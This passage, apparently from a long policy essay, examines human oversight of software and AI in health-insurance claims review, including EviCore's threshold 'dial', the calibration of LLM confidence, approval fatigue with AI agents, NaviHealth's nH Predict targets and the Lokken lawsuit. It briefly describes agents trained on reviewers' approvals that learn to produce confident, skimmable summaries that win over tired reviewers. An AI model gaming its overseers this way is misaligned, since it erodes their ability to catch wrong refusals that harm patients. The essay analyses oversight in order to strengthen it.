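Whoever sets the threshold for human review influences how many patients the insurer refuses, even if the software never refuses anyone. EviCore, a company owned by Cigna, reviews prior authorization requests for insurers that together cover about 100 million people. In an investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that EviCore's algorithm can approve a request but can't deny one. It sends the rest to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial, so on paper the process is close to human-in-command design.

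Former EviCore employees described a setting that some insiders called "the dial". The company's algorithm estimates each request's chance of approval. EviCore could send everything below 95% to reviewers if it wanted more denials, or only requests below 75% if it wanted fewer. Several former employees said EviCore sometimes changed the setting without its clients' knowledge when it hadn't saved them enough money to show its value. Cigna replied that EviCore used algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care, and that the teams developing them worked separately from the reviewers.

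Sending more requests to review can be justified, since reviewers will catch more unnecessary care and some of the extra denials may be correct. It depends on why the insurer raises the threshold. The insurer is applying the formula if it does so because a sample revealed more bad approvals, but it is using escalation to produce denials if it does so because a client expected larger savings.

Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that arbitrarily changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standard. Insurers will therefore have to control the review threshold themselves. The simplest way is to treat it as one of the rules, so that the policy owner signs each change and records the reason.

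### Whether software can tell when it may be wrong

The formula needs a value for *p*. For a fixed rule, staff can estimate it from a sample. A language model can also output a confidence level with each answer, and insurers will be tempted to use that figure because getting it takes almost no extra work. It is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

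*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them since replaced by newer ones. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. If the same nine-point gap applied to an answer given with 95% confidence, the real chance of error would be 14%, and the expected loss on the $600 claim would be $84, more than twice the cost of a review.

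The models were most overconfident on hard questions. When they had to guess someone's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy tests they tended to be underconfident. A claims system that relied on stated confidence would therefore escalate some easy cases unnecessarily and fail to escalate some hard ones.

Newer models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and squared the difference between each stated probability and the result. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The best two averaged 0.103. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini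 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model and one of Google's more recent at the time. Insurers may well prefer small, cheap models because they process millions of pages. The questions covered puzzles, arithmetic and obscure facts, so an insurer would need to repeat the test on its own records.

Poor calibration is often fixable if the model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve.

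An insurer can use that ordering by taking past cases with known answers, grouping them by the model's stated confidence and measuring how often the model was right in each group. If it was right in 86% of the cases where it stated 95% confidence, the software then treats "95%" as 86%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy in four models from 16 to 27 percentage points to at most about 3. The correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a new drug or a redesigned hospital form can suddenly make it wrong.

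Some kinds of case will have too few past examples to measure an error rate. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes software that tracks which line of treatment a patient has reached. The software starts with a prior estimate of its error rate and updates it whenever clinicians reverse one of its answers. Suppose the prior estimate is 10% and counts as much as 20 reviewed cases. If clinicians reverse 12 out of 40 answers, the new estimate is (2 + 12) ÷ (20 + 40), or 23%. If they kept reversing 30% of answers, the estimate would approach 30% with more reviews.

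### Knowing when to hand over

In computer science, a system abstains when it declines to answer and defers when it passes the question to a person. To defer well, it must also account for whether the person would do better. A clinician may be no better than the model at reading an illegible fax, so the software should request a clean copy from the hospital.

Abstention matters most when nobody else will look at the case. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) points out that when AI prescribes drugs on its own, only the model's confidence determines whether a decision reaches a clinician. Software that approves claims on its own is in much the same position. The paper also refers to a 2021 finding that four widely cited medical models already in use had no way to abstain.

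*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the queue to the calculation. In its model, the software defers when the expected cost of its error exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of the added delay to the queue. If that delay costs $20, the limit in the $600 example rises from 6.7% to 10%, so the software decides more of the doubtful cases itself when reviewers are busy. When the queue is full, it decides all of them. An insurer might accept this for small payments. For denials, when the queue is full, either the patient must wait or the insurer must pay the claim.

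Saketos and colleagues also deal with the missing feedback when software accepts its own answers and nobody checks whether they are right. If 80% of its high-confidence answers are right and experts check the first five, there is a one-in-three chance that all five are correct. A naive system would then stop sending such answers to experts, and the 20% error rate would go undetected. Their method assumes the worst about a confidence level until experts have checked enough answers at that level, which worked well in their tests on mathematics and medical exam questions. It also assumes that the model's accuracy stays the same over time, so an insurer should keep sampling answers even after the early results look good.

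The experts in that model are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, note that existing methods treat human accuracy as constant, although people tire. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. Their system counts the cases a reviewer has handled and sends more new cases to the AI as she tires. It outperformed other methods, but the reviewers were simulated and their fatigue followed a formula. A claims system can instead use the count to decide when to hold a difficult refusal until the next morning or give it to a rested reviewer.

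### A week of 10,000 requests

Consider an invented insurer that receives 10,000 requests in a week.

| What happens | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software approves under a rule | 7,000 |
| Software closes on administrative rules, such as exact duplicates | 800 |
| Software escalates a clinical question | 1,500 |
| Software escalates another exception | 700 |

At 20 minutes each, the 1,500 clinical cases take 500 hours. A full-time clinician might have 30 hours a week left for cases after training, meetings and conversations with patients' doctors.

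| Clinicians | Hours available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 630 | Cases fill about 80% of the time |
| 17 | 510 | Cases fill 98% of the time, so one illness starts a backlog |
| 8 | 240 | 780 cases a week go undecided, or each case gets 9.6 minutes |

The spare 20% keeps waits down because requests don't arrive evenly. In a simple queueing model with one reviewer and random arrivals, a 20-minute case waits 80 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and more than six hours at 95%. A team sharing one queue has shorter waits, but they also climb steeply as the team approaches full load.

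The insurer needs other staff too. If the 700 remaining exceptions take ten minutes each, they occupy about five people at the same load. Reading 200 random approvals takes nearly three more clinicians. If a small change in the threshold sends just 1% of the rule-based approvals to clinicians, the insurer needs roughly one more clinician.

Suppose the insurer hires only eight clinicians. The backlog grows by 780 cases a week, and the insurer starts to miss legal deadlines. A manager could ask for 13 more clinicians, but having the software draft a conclusion for each case, so that a clinician can finish in under ten minutes, is far easier. The insurer has then returned to an approval design without anyone deciding to. If the software also learns from reversals, the problem becomes harder to see, because hurried clinicians reverse fewer answers, which lowers the estimated error rate and leads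 the software to escalate fewer cases.

Some reviewers may have much less time than that. Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes, often outside her specialty. EviCore said its clinical staff were highly engaged and satisfied. At Miller's pace, five clinicians could decide all of the invented insurer's cases for the week, which explains the appeal of such a quota. The doctors who signed PxDx denials in batches worked even faster.

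Before cutting the time per case, the policy owner should look at why cases escalate. If 300 of the 1,500 cases involve the same question and clinicians nearly always answer yes, a new approval rule would save 100 hours a week, the work of about four clinicians.

### Who may set a rule aside

An exception decider should be able to settle most non-medical cases alone. For example, she can accept the knee patient's late appeal without making the patient persuade three departments. The insurer can require a second signature for large sums. The clinical reviewer decides exceptions sought on medical grounds, such as a past reaction to the drug that a step therapy rule requires. The policy owner is a poor choice to decide exceptions to her own rule, because each one is evidence that the rule has a fault.

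Deciders should make exceptions only in the claimant's favour. If the plan covers a treatment and a decider refuses it as an exception, the insurer has broken its promise to the patient. A decider who thinks a rule is too generous can tell the person responsible for it, who can change it for everyone with proper notice.

Insurance Thought Leadership recommends that every consequential decision have one named owner who can defend it "from a blank whiteboard, no model in the room". A short written record makes that possible. For the late appeal it might read:

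- **Rule:** appeal deadline, version 4.
- **Result under the rule:** reject the appeal as nine days late.
- **What the rule missed:** we sent the denial to an address she had already asked us to change.
- **Decision:** accept the appeal.
- **Decided by:** the decider's name and the date.
- **Would this apply to others?** Yes, to anyone whose letter we misdirected.

Deciders should record a specific reason for each exception they grant, because nobody could use a reason such as "good cause" to search for similar cases. They should record refusals in the same way. Otherwise the insurer can't count the people it turned away or tell whether two deciders treat the same facts differently.

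Suppose 40 people ask for extra time in one quarter, deciders accept 31 requests, and 24 of those involve a wrong address. The deadline rule is plainly flawed. The policy owner could change it so that the deadline starts only when the insurer writes to the correct address. She should also search for patients whose letters went astray and who never appealed, because they had less chance to ask than the 24 who did. An insurer might require a written answer from her after five similar exceptions in a quarter. Five is arbitrary, but without a threshold the deciders may keep making the same correction for years.

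Some repeated exceptions shouldn't become approval rules. Past drug reactions range from a mild rash to a collapse, so a rule that accepted any "reaction" would approve the more expensive drug for some patients who could safely try the cheaper one. Doctors would also soon learn to write "reaction" to get approval. Instead, the policy owner can have the software send every recorded reaction straight to a clinician, who decides how serious it was.

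In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, which means correcting a single output, from systemic oversight, which means looking across many cases and redesigning the system. They also warn of an illusion of control, where people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. Someone who decides exceptions is partly in that position if their reports never reach the policy owner.

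Software could make this connection automatically by learning from each exception. In the system that tracks lines of treatment, a clinician's earlier ruling can change the software's answer in a later case. That saves work, but in a claims system it would let one tired decider's judgement become a coverage rule that nobody had approved. It is safer for the software to propose the change and for the policy owner to test and sign it, as they would any other rule change.

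### Agents that ask for approval as they work

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. Datos Insights' trade commentary *AI Oversight Isn't a Yes-or-No Question* describes a hypothetical agent that receives a report of a loss, checks coverage, estimates the damage from photographs, looks for signs of fraud and starts the payment, with no person involved. A more cautious insurer might have the agent ask for permission at each step, which seems to put a person firmly in charge.

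*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that asking people to approve an agent's actions often weakens their oversight. Users who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also have to follow a long, fast stream of plans, searches and intermediate results. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Over time, people who let an agent do the work lose the skills they need to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation, where operators become less prepared to take over when a machine fails as the machine does more of the work.

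Reviewer fatigue can also distort the agent's training. If developers count each approval as a success and train the agent on it, they may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries that get tired reviewers to agree.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper rather than an experiment, and much of its evidence about agents comes from programming and from users' own reports. Professional claims reviewers might cope better than those users. The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That distinction seems right for claims, where an action may be sending a refusal letter.

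In the hypothetical week, asking clinicians for six approvals on each of the 1,500 clinical cases would produce 9,000 prompts, or about 430 for each of the 21 clinicians. At 30 seconds each, the prompts would take 75 hours, which is 15% of the time set aside for judging cases. The right answer would nearly always be yes, and by the sixth prompt on a case, the clinician would be approving a conclusion based on five steps she had barely looked at.

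Better software reduces errors, but reviewers may still miss the ones that remain. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes an agent that recommends whether to insure a business. A second agent checks the recommendation for mistakes, and an underwriter then accepts, changes or overrides it. The system escalates a case immediately when its uncertainty is high or the two agents can't reach a stable answer. In 500 test cases, adding the second agent raised accuracy from 92% to 96% and cut the rate of unsupported statements from 11.3% to 3.8%. An underwriter who accepted every recommendation would still make about 20 wrong decisions, and after seeing so many good recommendations, she might not be looking for mistakes. The experiment can't show how many she would catch, because it counted the human experts' decisions as correct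 by definition.

The insurer should decide in advance what an agent may do on a claim without asking a person. The agent could read the record, request missing documents and list the relevant passages, because a person can easily correct mistakes in that work. It would be technically unable to send a refusal. When it reached a question of judgement, it would stop and give the clinician the record and the open question, with no recommendation, so that she would make one substantive decision instead of six minor ones.

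Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work and showing the user all of it at once. This makes sense for one patient's file, because the clinician can see how the steps fit together, but doing it for fifty patients' refusals recreates PxDx. Mitchell and colleagues further recommend that users record their own view before seeing the agent's and regularly do some of the work unaided. Clinicians in a human-in-command system do both whenever they decide an escalated case from the record. However, they see mostly difficult cases and may lose their sense of what is ordinary, so reviewing the random sample of approvals gives them useful practice as well as checking the software.

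## Keeping clinical decisions with clinicians

Suppose the knee patient is on her twelfth day in the rehabilitation facility and her therapists have asked the insurer for another week. The software correctly escalates the request to a clinical reviewer. The reviewer could still accept someone else's answer, depending on what she sees first, how long she has to review the file, and what happens to her if she approves the extra week.

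### What makes a decision the clinician's own

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws on a theory that a person can oversee AI effectively only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (she isn't exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. A clinician who decides claims needs more specific versions of all four.

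The clinician's specialty has to fit the case. A rehabilitation doctor knows what most people can manage twelve days after a knee replacement, but a dermatologist with the same licence may not. The clinician also needs the whole record, including notes from the nurses and therapists who see the patient every day, and a way to ask about anything missing from it. Medical records often lack information about a patient's social support, as Mello and colleagues point out, and that support may determine whether the patient can go home.

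The clinician also needs enough time. A 20-minute review of a 300-page record allows four seconds a page, so the insurer has to let her spend an hour on some cases without penalty.

The file should open with a question rather than a proposed answer. For a stay in a skilled nursing facility, the question could be whether the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there, which is among Medicare's conditions for coverage. The reviewer can answer this from the record. A prompt such as "projected discharge today, extend?" would put her back in the position of approving the system's answer.

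Approving a claim should be no harder or riskier for the reviewer than refusing it. If every approval needs a supervisor's signature, or if she must attend retraining after a run of approvals, she isn't as free to approve claims as she is to refuse them.

The clinician should also write her reasons in her own words. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated how private Medicare plans cut off rehabilitation. A woman who arranges rehabilitation for patients leaving a Massachusetts hospital told them that insurers always gave her the same response: "The patient can be managed in a lower level of care." An insurer could send that sentence to anyone. A patient can check and dispute a specific reason, such as "She climbed twelve stairs unaided on Tuesday, and her daughter is staying with her for a month."

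### The order of review

A reviewer can use software without starting from its answer if she works in this order:

1. She reads the request and the record. Her screen shows no score, projected date or suggested outcome.
2. She records a provisional judgement (approve, refuse or find out more) and the facts behind it. The system saves this so that nobody can alter it later.
3. She looks at any software output, such as a predicted length of stay or a list of criteria that the patient seems not to meet.
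4. If the output conflicts with her judgement, she goes back to the record to find out why.
5. She decides. If she has changed her mind, she names the fact that changed it.

Suppose a reviewer plans to approve an extra week of a patient's stay, but the software points her to a note that the patient climbed stairs unaided. If she had missed the note, she has a good reason to reconsider. If the software instead gives her only an end date based on other patients' stays, she learns something about similar patients but not why this patient's therapists want another week.

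Experiments in other fields suggest that it matters whether people make a judgment before or after seeing the AI's, though judging first doesn't always help. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists identify findings in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't make them take longer.

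That experiment suggests that reviewing first makes people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The trade-off may still be worthwhile for refusals, because a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, got a more encouraging result with 199 people doing a nutrition task. They tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. Neither experiment involved long patient records or a growing queue of claims, so an insurer would have to run its own test before relying on the size of either effect.

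Even if recording a provisional judgement added only two minutes to each case, the invented insurer with 1,500 clinical cases a week would need 50 more hours a week, or about two more clinicians. It could recover some of that time by letting the reviewer stop at step 2 whenever she is ready to approve. The software might have corrected some of those approvals, so the insurer should include them in the sample that clinicians check.

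Checking finished answers also seems to be unpleasant work. Faas and colleagues ran four design workshops in which people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers (about 15 seconds each). Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches such as making sure borderline cases were graded fairly. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better interfaces, not to measure accuracy, but they give some reason to expect a clinician to stay more attentive if she has real questions to answer.

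### Who should summarise the record

A reviewer's provisional judgement isn't very independent if it is based on a software-written summary. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries can give reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses more complex ones without an AI-curated summary or a recommended denial. They accept that this would save less time.

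Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations* takes the opposite view, arguing that people alone can't handle the volume of prior authorization requests well. Medicare Advantage plans received nearly 53 million in 2024. Under the article's proposal, AI would read the documents, reconstruct the timeline, match the facts to the guidelines and draft a synthesis of the evidence, and a clinician would make every denial in her own name. The article predicts that reviewers without this help will do visibly worse work than those who have it.

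The article does not test summaries, but the problem it describes is real. A tired doctor can easily miss one line about a fall on page 212, so an insurer that avoids summaries may just replace the software's omissions with the doctor's.

A summary can also mislead by leaving out a fact, even if everything in it is true. A case manager at a Texas hospital complained in writing that NaviHealth, which manages rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, refused nursing-facility care to patients who could walk 50 feet, even if they lived alone or had poor balance. If a summary reports that a patient "walks 50 feet with a walker" but omits that she lives alone, the reviewer has no reason to look for the missing fact. Matching facts to guidelines comes closer to making the clinical decision, since "criterion 3 not met" is close to a recommended denial.

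A randomised trial could largely settle the dispute. Clinicians would decide complex requests with the record alone, with a search tool that quotes passages from it, or with an AI summary. Some summaries would contain deliberate omissions and errors. A panel of specialists with no time limit would read each record and decide the correct answer. Researchers should count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, and record how long each decision took and whether the clinician opened the original pages.

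The trial would need roughly 700 decisions in each group to detect a rise in wrong refusals from 10% to 15%, and more if each clinician decided many of them. It should also run for several weeks, because reviewers may check the first summaries carefully and stop checking after fifty good ones. If reviewers with summaries found more of the decisive facts and made no more wrong refusals, even when the summaries were flawed, the case for a ban would be weak. If their wrong refusals occurred mostly in cases with flawed summaries, Mello and colleagues would have the better argument. Summaries might also help with 300-page records but do harm with 20-page ones.

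Until someone runs such a trial, the search tool looks like the best compromise for complex cases. The reviewer asks her own questions ("any falls since surgery?"), and the software returns relevant passages with page numbers. It may miss a passage, but she decides what the case is about. Withholding the recommended denial is an easier decision, because she doesn't need one to find facts in a long record.

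### How nH Predict forecast a patient's stay

NaviHealth's dispute with its own staff shows how clinicians can lose control of a decision even when software only makes a forecast. NaviHealth offered to manage Medicare Advantage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and to share in any savings. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought the company in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion.

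NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares each patient with similar people in a database of about six million past patients. Ross and Herman describe a case manager using it for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager entered his diagnoses and answered questions such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon. Within minutes the tool estimated that he would stay 17 days. Its reports also estimate how much therapy patients will need and what help they will need afterwards.

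Several former employees found these forecasts useful. A family that knows the likely discharge date can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. But the tool estimates how long similar patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A model trained on their stays will treat those early departures as normal.

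Even a perfect forecast of the average stay would be too short for many patients. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose projected stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for 16 days beyond that. As of 2023, NaviHealth had published no scientific study of how well its tool performed in practice.

Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The tool projected a 15-day stay. A couple of days after the projected date, she received notice that payment had ended, although staff still had to move her with a mechanical lift. She stayed for nearly three months, and her bill came to almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that it should be paid in full. The timing suggests that the forecast mattered, but it doesn't prove that the person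 who ended her coverage relied on it.

The records are more direct in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Two days before her insurer issued the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, and she had a different insurer.

### The 1% target

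According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, in 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length nH Predict had projected. For 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The case managers, also called care coordinators, are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They follow patients through their stays and prepare the files that doctors review.

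The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. Suppose she has 27 patients, the number on one case manager's list, and the tool projects 17 days for each. That makes 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five extra days for the whole group. One patient who needs another week of intravenous antibiotics puts her over the limit unless another patient leaves early. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who quickly went back to hospital, so a patient who got worse could help her meet it.

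Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing its performance goals. Those goals included the length-of-stay target, but she had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload. Company documents provide strong evidence of the target, but the evidence of how managers enforced it comes mainly from former employees, most of them anonymous.

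A training document told coordinators that if a nurse argued a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should explain that the forecast already adjusted for severity. It suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" A NaviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. The question is reasonable if the coordinator can act on the answer, but the 1% target gave coordinators a strong reason not to.

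### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth told STAT that NaviHealth did not use a tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1% target relied on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If a coordinator missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into the reasons, but they wouldn't apply the target to an individual patient's care or judge the employee on it alone.

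UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on staff declarations. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director. The director reviews the patient's clinical information individually and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, who train for eight to twelve weeks when they join.

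By this account, NaviHealth leaves refusals to doctors, as EviCore does. But UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use the tool to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay is still necessary, though they make the final choice. The forecast can therefore affect when somebody first questions a patient's stay, even if it doesn't affect the decision that follows.

The forecast may also affect what the doctor reads. According to STAT, the coordinator assembles the medical records and decides whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. A medical director could honestly say that he never looked at the forecast, yet still depend on a file prepared by someone whose performance review took the forecast into account.

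A coordinator's support also didn't guarantee more time. In 2021, some coordinators complained internally that physician reviewers had gone against their recommendations and cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior clinical manager told STAT that the company wasn't aware of these complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document in a case.

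### When a forecast becomes an instruction

Former employees objected mostly to how managers used the tool, rather than to the tool itself. A coordinator can weigh a 17-day forecast against what she sees at the bedside. Once her manager counts the days beyond 17 against her, she has to treat the forecast as an instruction, even if the company still calls it a guide. Hiding the forecast until she has recorded her own judgement wouldn't help much, because she would know that she would have to answer for any difference between the two.

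The target also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. Early in 2023, the coordinators covered in one internal presentation kept their patients' stays within 1% of the projection. Nobody can tell from the lengths of stay alone whether the forecasts were excellent or staff were making the stays fit them. If NaviHealth added those stays to its database, the tool would learn from discharges that its own forecasts had helped cause.

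An insurer has a legitimate reason to watch how long patients stay. For decades some nursing homes made money by keeping people longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home. But a supervisor can check long stays by reading a sample of the files to see whether each patient met Medicare's criteria. A coordinator who kept a patient for 30 days because the patient needed daily skilled care would pass that check, however far the stay was from the forecast.

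### What the court has ordered in *Lokken*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his care after about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of it, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter by the insurance critic Wendell Potter. Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to deny care.

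In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the main question is whether they did. The Cigna suit over PxDx depends on a similar promise.

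The plaintiffs then asked for a wide range of internal documents. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted part of the request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must hand over | What she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Documents since January 2017 on how it assesses claims for skilled nursing facilities, and its analyses of nH Predict | Documents on types of facility where it doesn't use the tool, and a broad request about accepted medical standards |
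| Development of the tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, and who built it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Purchase of NaviHealth | Documents on buying it to address claims for care after hospital, and on projected savings from those claims | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
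| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in claims for care after hospital | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all NaviHealth employees |
| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
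| People involved | Names and contact details of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients, and the names of those who trained staff to use the tool | The names of everyone involved in such decisions, who number in the thousands |

Without the data and source code, the plaintiffs will find it hard to test the forecasts' accuracy, but their contract claims concern who made the decisions. The incentive records may matter more, since they could show whether managers punished coordinators for departing from the forecast. UnitedHealth wanted to exclude everything from before July 2019, when NaviHealth started this work for its plans. Elkins disagreed because a change in incentives, discipline or denials after that date could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. She left the question of whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage for later in the case.

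The court extended UnitedHealth's deadline to comply from 30 March to 29 April, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action.

The plaintiffs also say that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the claims review they had been promised. On 10 August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) of 17 August argues that the company had known about the overpayment theory for years and raised the defence too late. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth had filed a new answer to the complaint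 by 29 September, but the court had not yet certified a class.

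## Assigning authority, incentives and the power to stop the system

The staff evaluations in *Lokken* matter because a company can give a coordinator the authority to extend a patient's stay and then rate her poorly for using it. An insurer that wants people in command has to assign powers clearly and then make sure that pay and targets don't discourage staff from using them.

### Who holds which power

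The board of directors sets the risk limits, such as which kinds of claims the software may finish alone, the largest sum it may approve and the longest a patient may wait for a person. Directors who meet a few times a year can't read thousands of rules, so a policy owner approves each one. Operations staff run the rules, clinicians decide clinical cases, and an audit function that reports directly to the board checks everyone else.

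| Power | Who holds it | Whom they must tell | What happens to waiting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set risk limits | Board | Policy owners, operations, auditor | The old limits apply until the new ones take effect |
| Approve or change a rule | Policy owner, after a clinician and a lawyer sign | Operations, reviewers, auditor | The insurer applies whichever version is better for the patient |
| Run the rules and staff the queues | Operations manager | Policy owner, if a queue nears its legal deadline | Urgent requests go first |
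| Decide a clinical case | Clinical reviewer | Patient and her doctor | The request stays open, and care under way continues, until the reviewer decides |
| Set a rule aside in one case | Exception decider | Policy owner | Only that case changes |
| Suspend a rule that can refuse, reduce or delay | Any reviewer, exception decider, policy owner, operations manager or auditor, acting alone | Policy owner and auditor within an hour, a board committee the next day | People decide them, and software sends no refusals |
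| Suspend a rule that only approves | Policy owner or chief medical officer | The same people, and doctors whose patients will wait longer | Software returns to the last sound version, or people decide by urgency |
| Stop the whole system | Chief medical officer or operations manager, acting alone | Board, regulator and vendor, the same day | Staff switch to the manual fallback |
| Restart a rule | Policy owner, after a clinician and a lawyer sign again | Auditor, and whoever suspended it | Staff also reopen cases that the faulty version decided |
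| Audit any of this | Independent audit function | Board | The auditor can send a case to a fresh reviewer |

One person can suspend a rule that refuses claims, but three must sign to restart it. A mistaken suspension wastes some of the insurer's staff time, whereas a mistaken restart means more patients are wrongly refused. The auditor can suspend a rule but takes no part in restarting it, because she may later have to judge whether the restart was sound.

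Suspending an approval rule needs tighter control because it can be used to refuse more people. A manager who is short of savings in December could suspend one, citing safety, and send thousands of extra requests to reviewers, much as EviCore's former employees said the company did with its dial. Whoever suspends an approval rule should record a clinical or technical reason that somebody else can check. The suspension should lapse after about a week unless the policy owner formally changes the rule.

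A small plan won't have a different person for each of these ten powers. The policy owner might also run operations, and the plan could hire an outside auditor. But whoever is responsible for savings still shouldn't decide clinical cases.

### Making the power to stop usable

Suppose a reviewer notices on a Friday afternoon that six files in a row lack the therapists' notes. She suspects the software has stopped reading attachments, but she isn't sure. If shutting the software down means persuading a vice-president and then answering for the backlog, she will probably finish her queue and mention the problem on Monday.

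Triggers that the policy owner sets in advance spare the reviewer some of that argument. For example, a rule might stop as soon as software issues a clinical refusal that no clinician decided, or when the model's version number differs from the one staff tested. It might also stop if, after at least 20 appeals, more than half have reversed the refusal. This last trigger would probably have stopped UMR's drug-screen rule much earlier. Because nobody can foresee every fault, a reviewer's honest doubt should also be enough to stop a rule.

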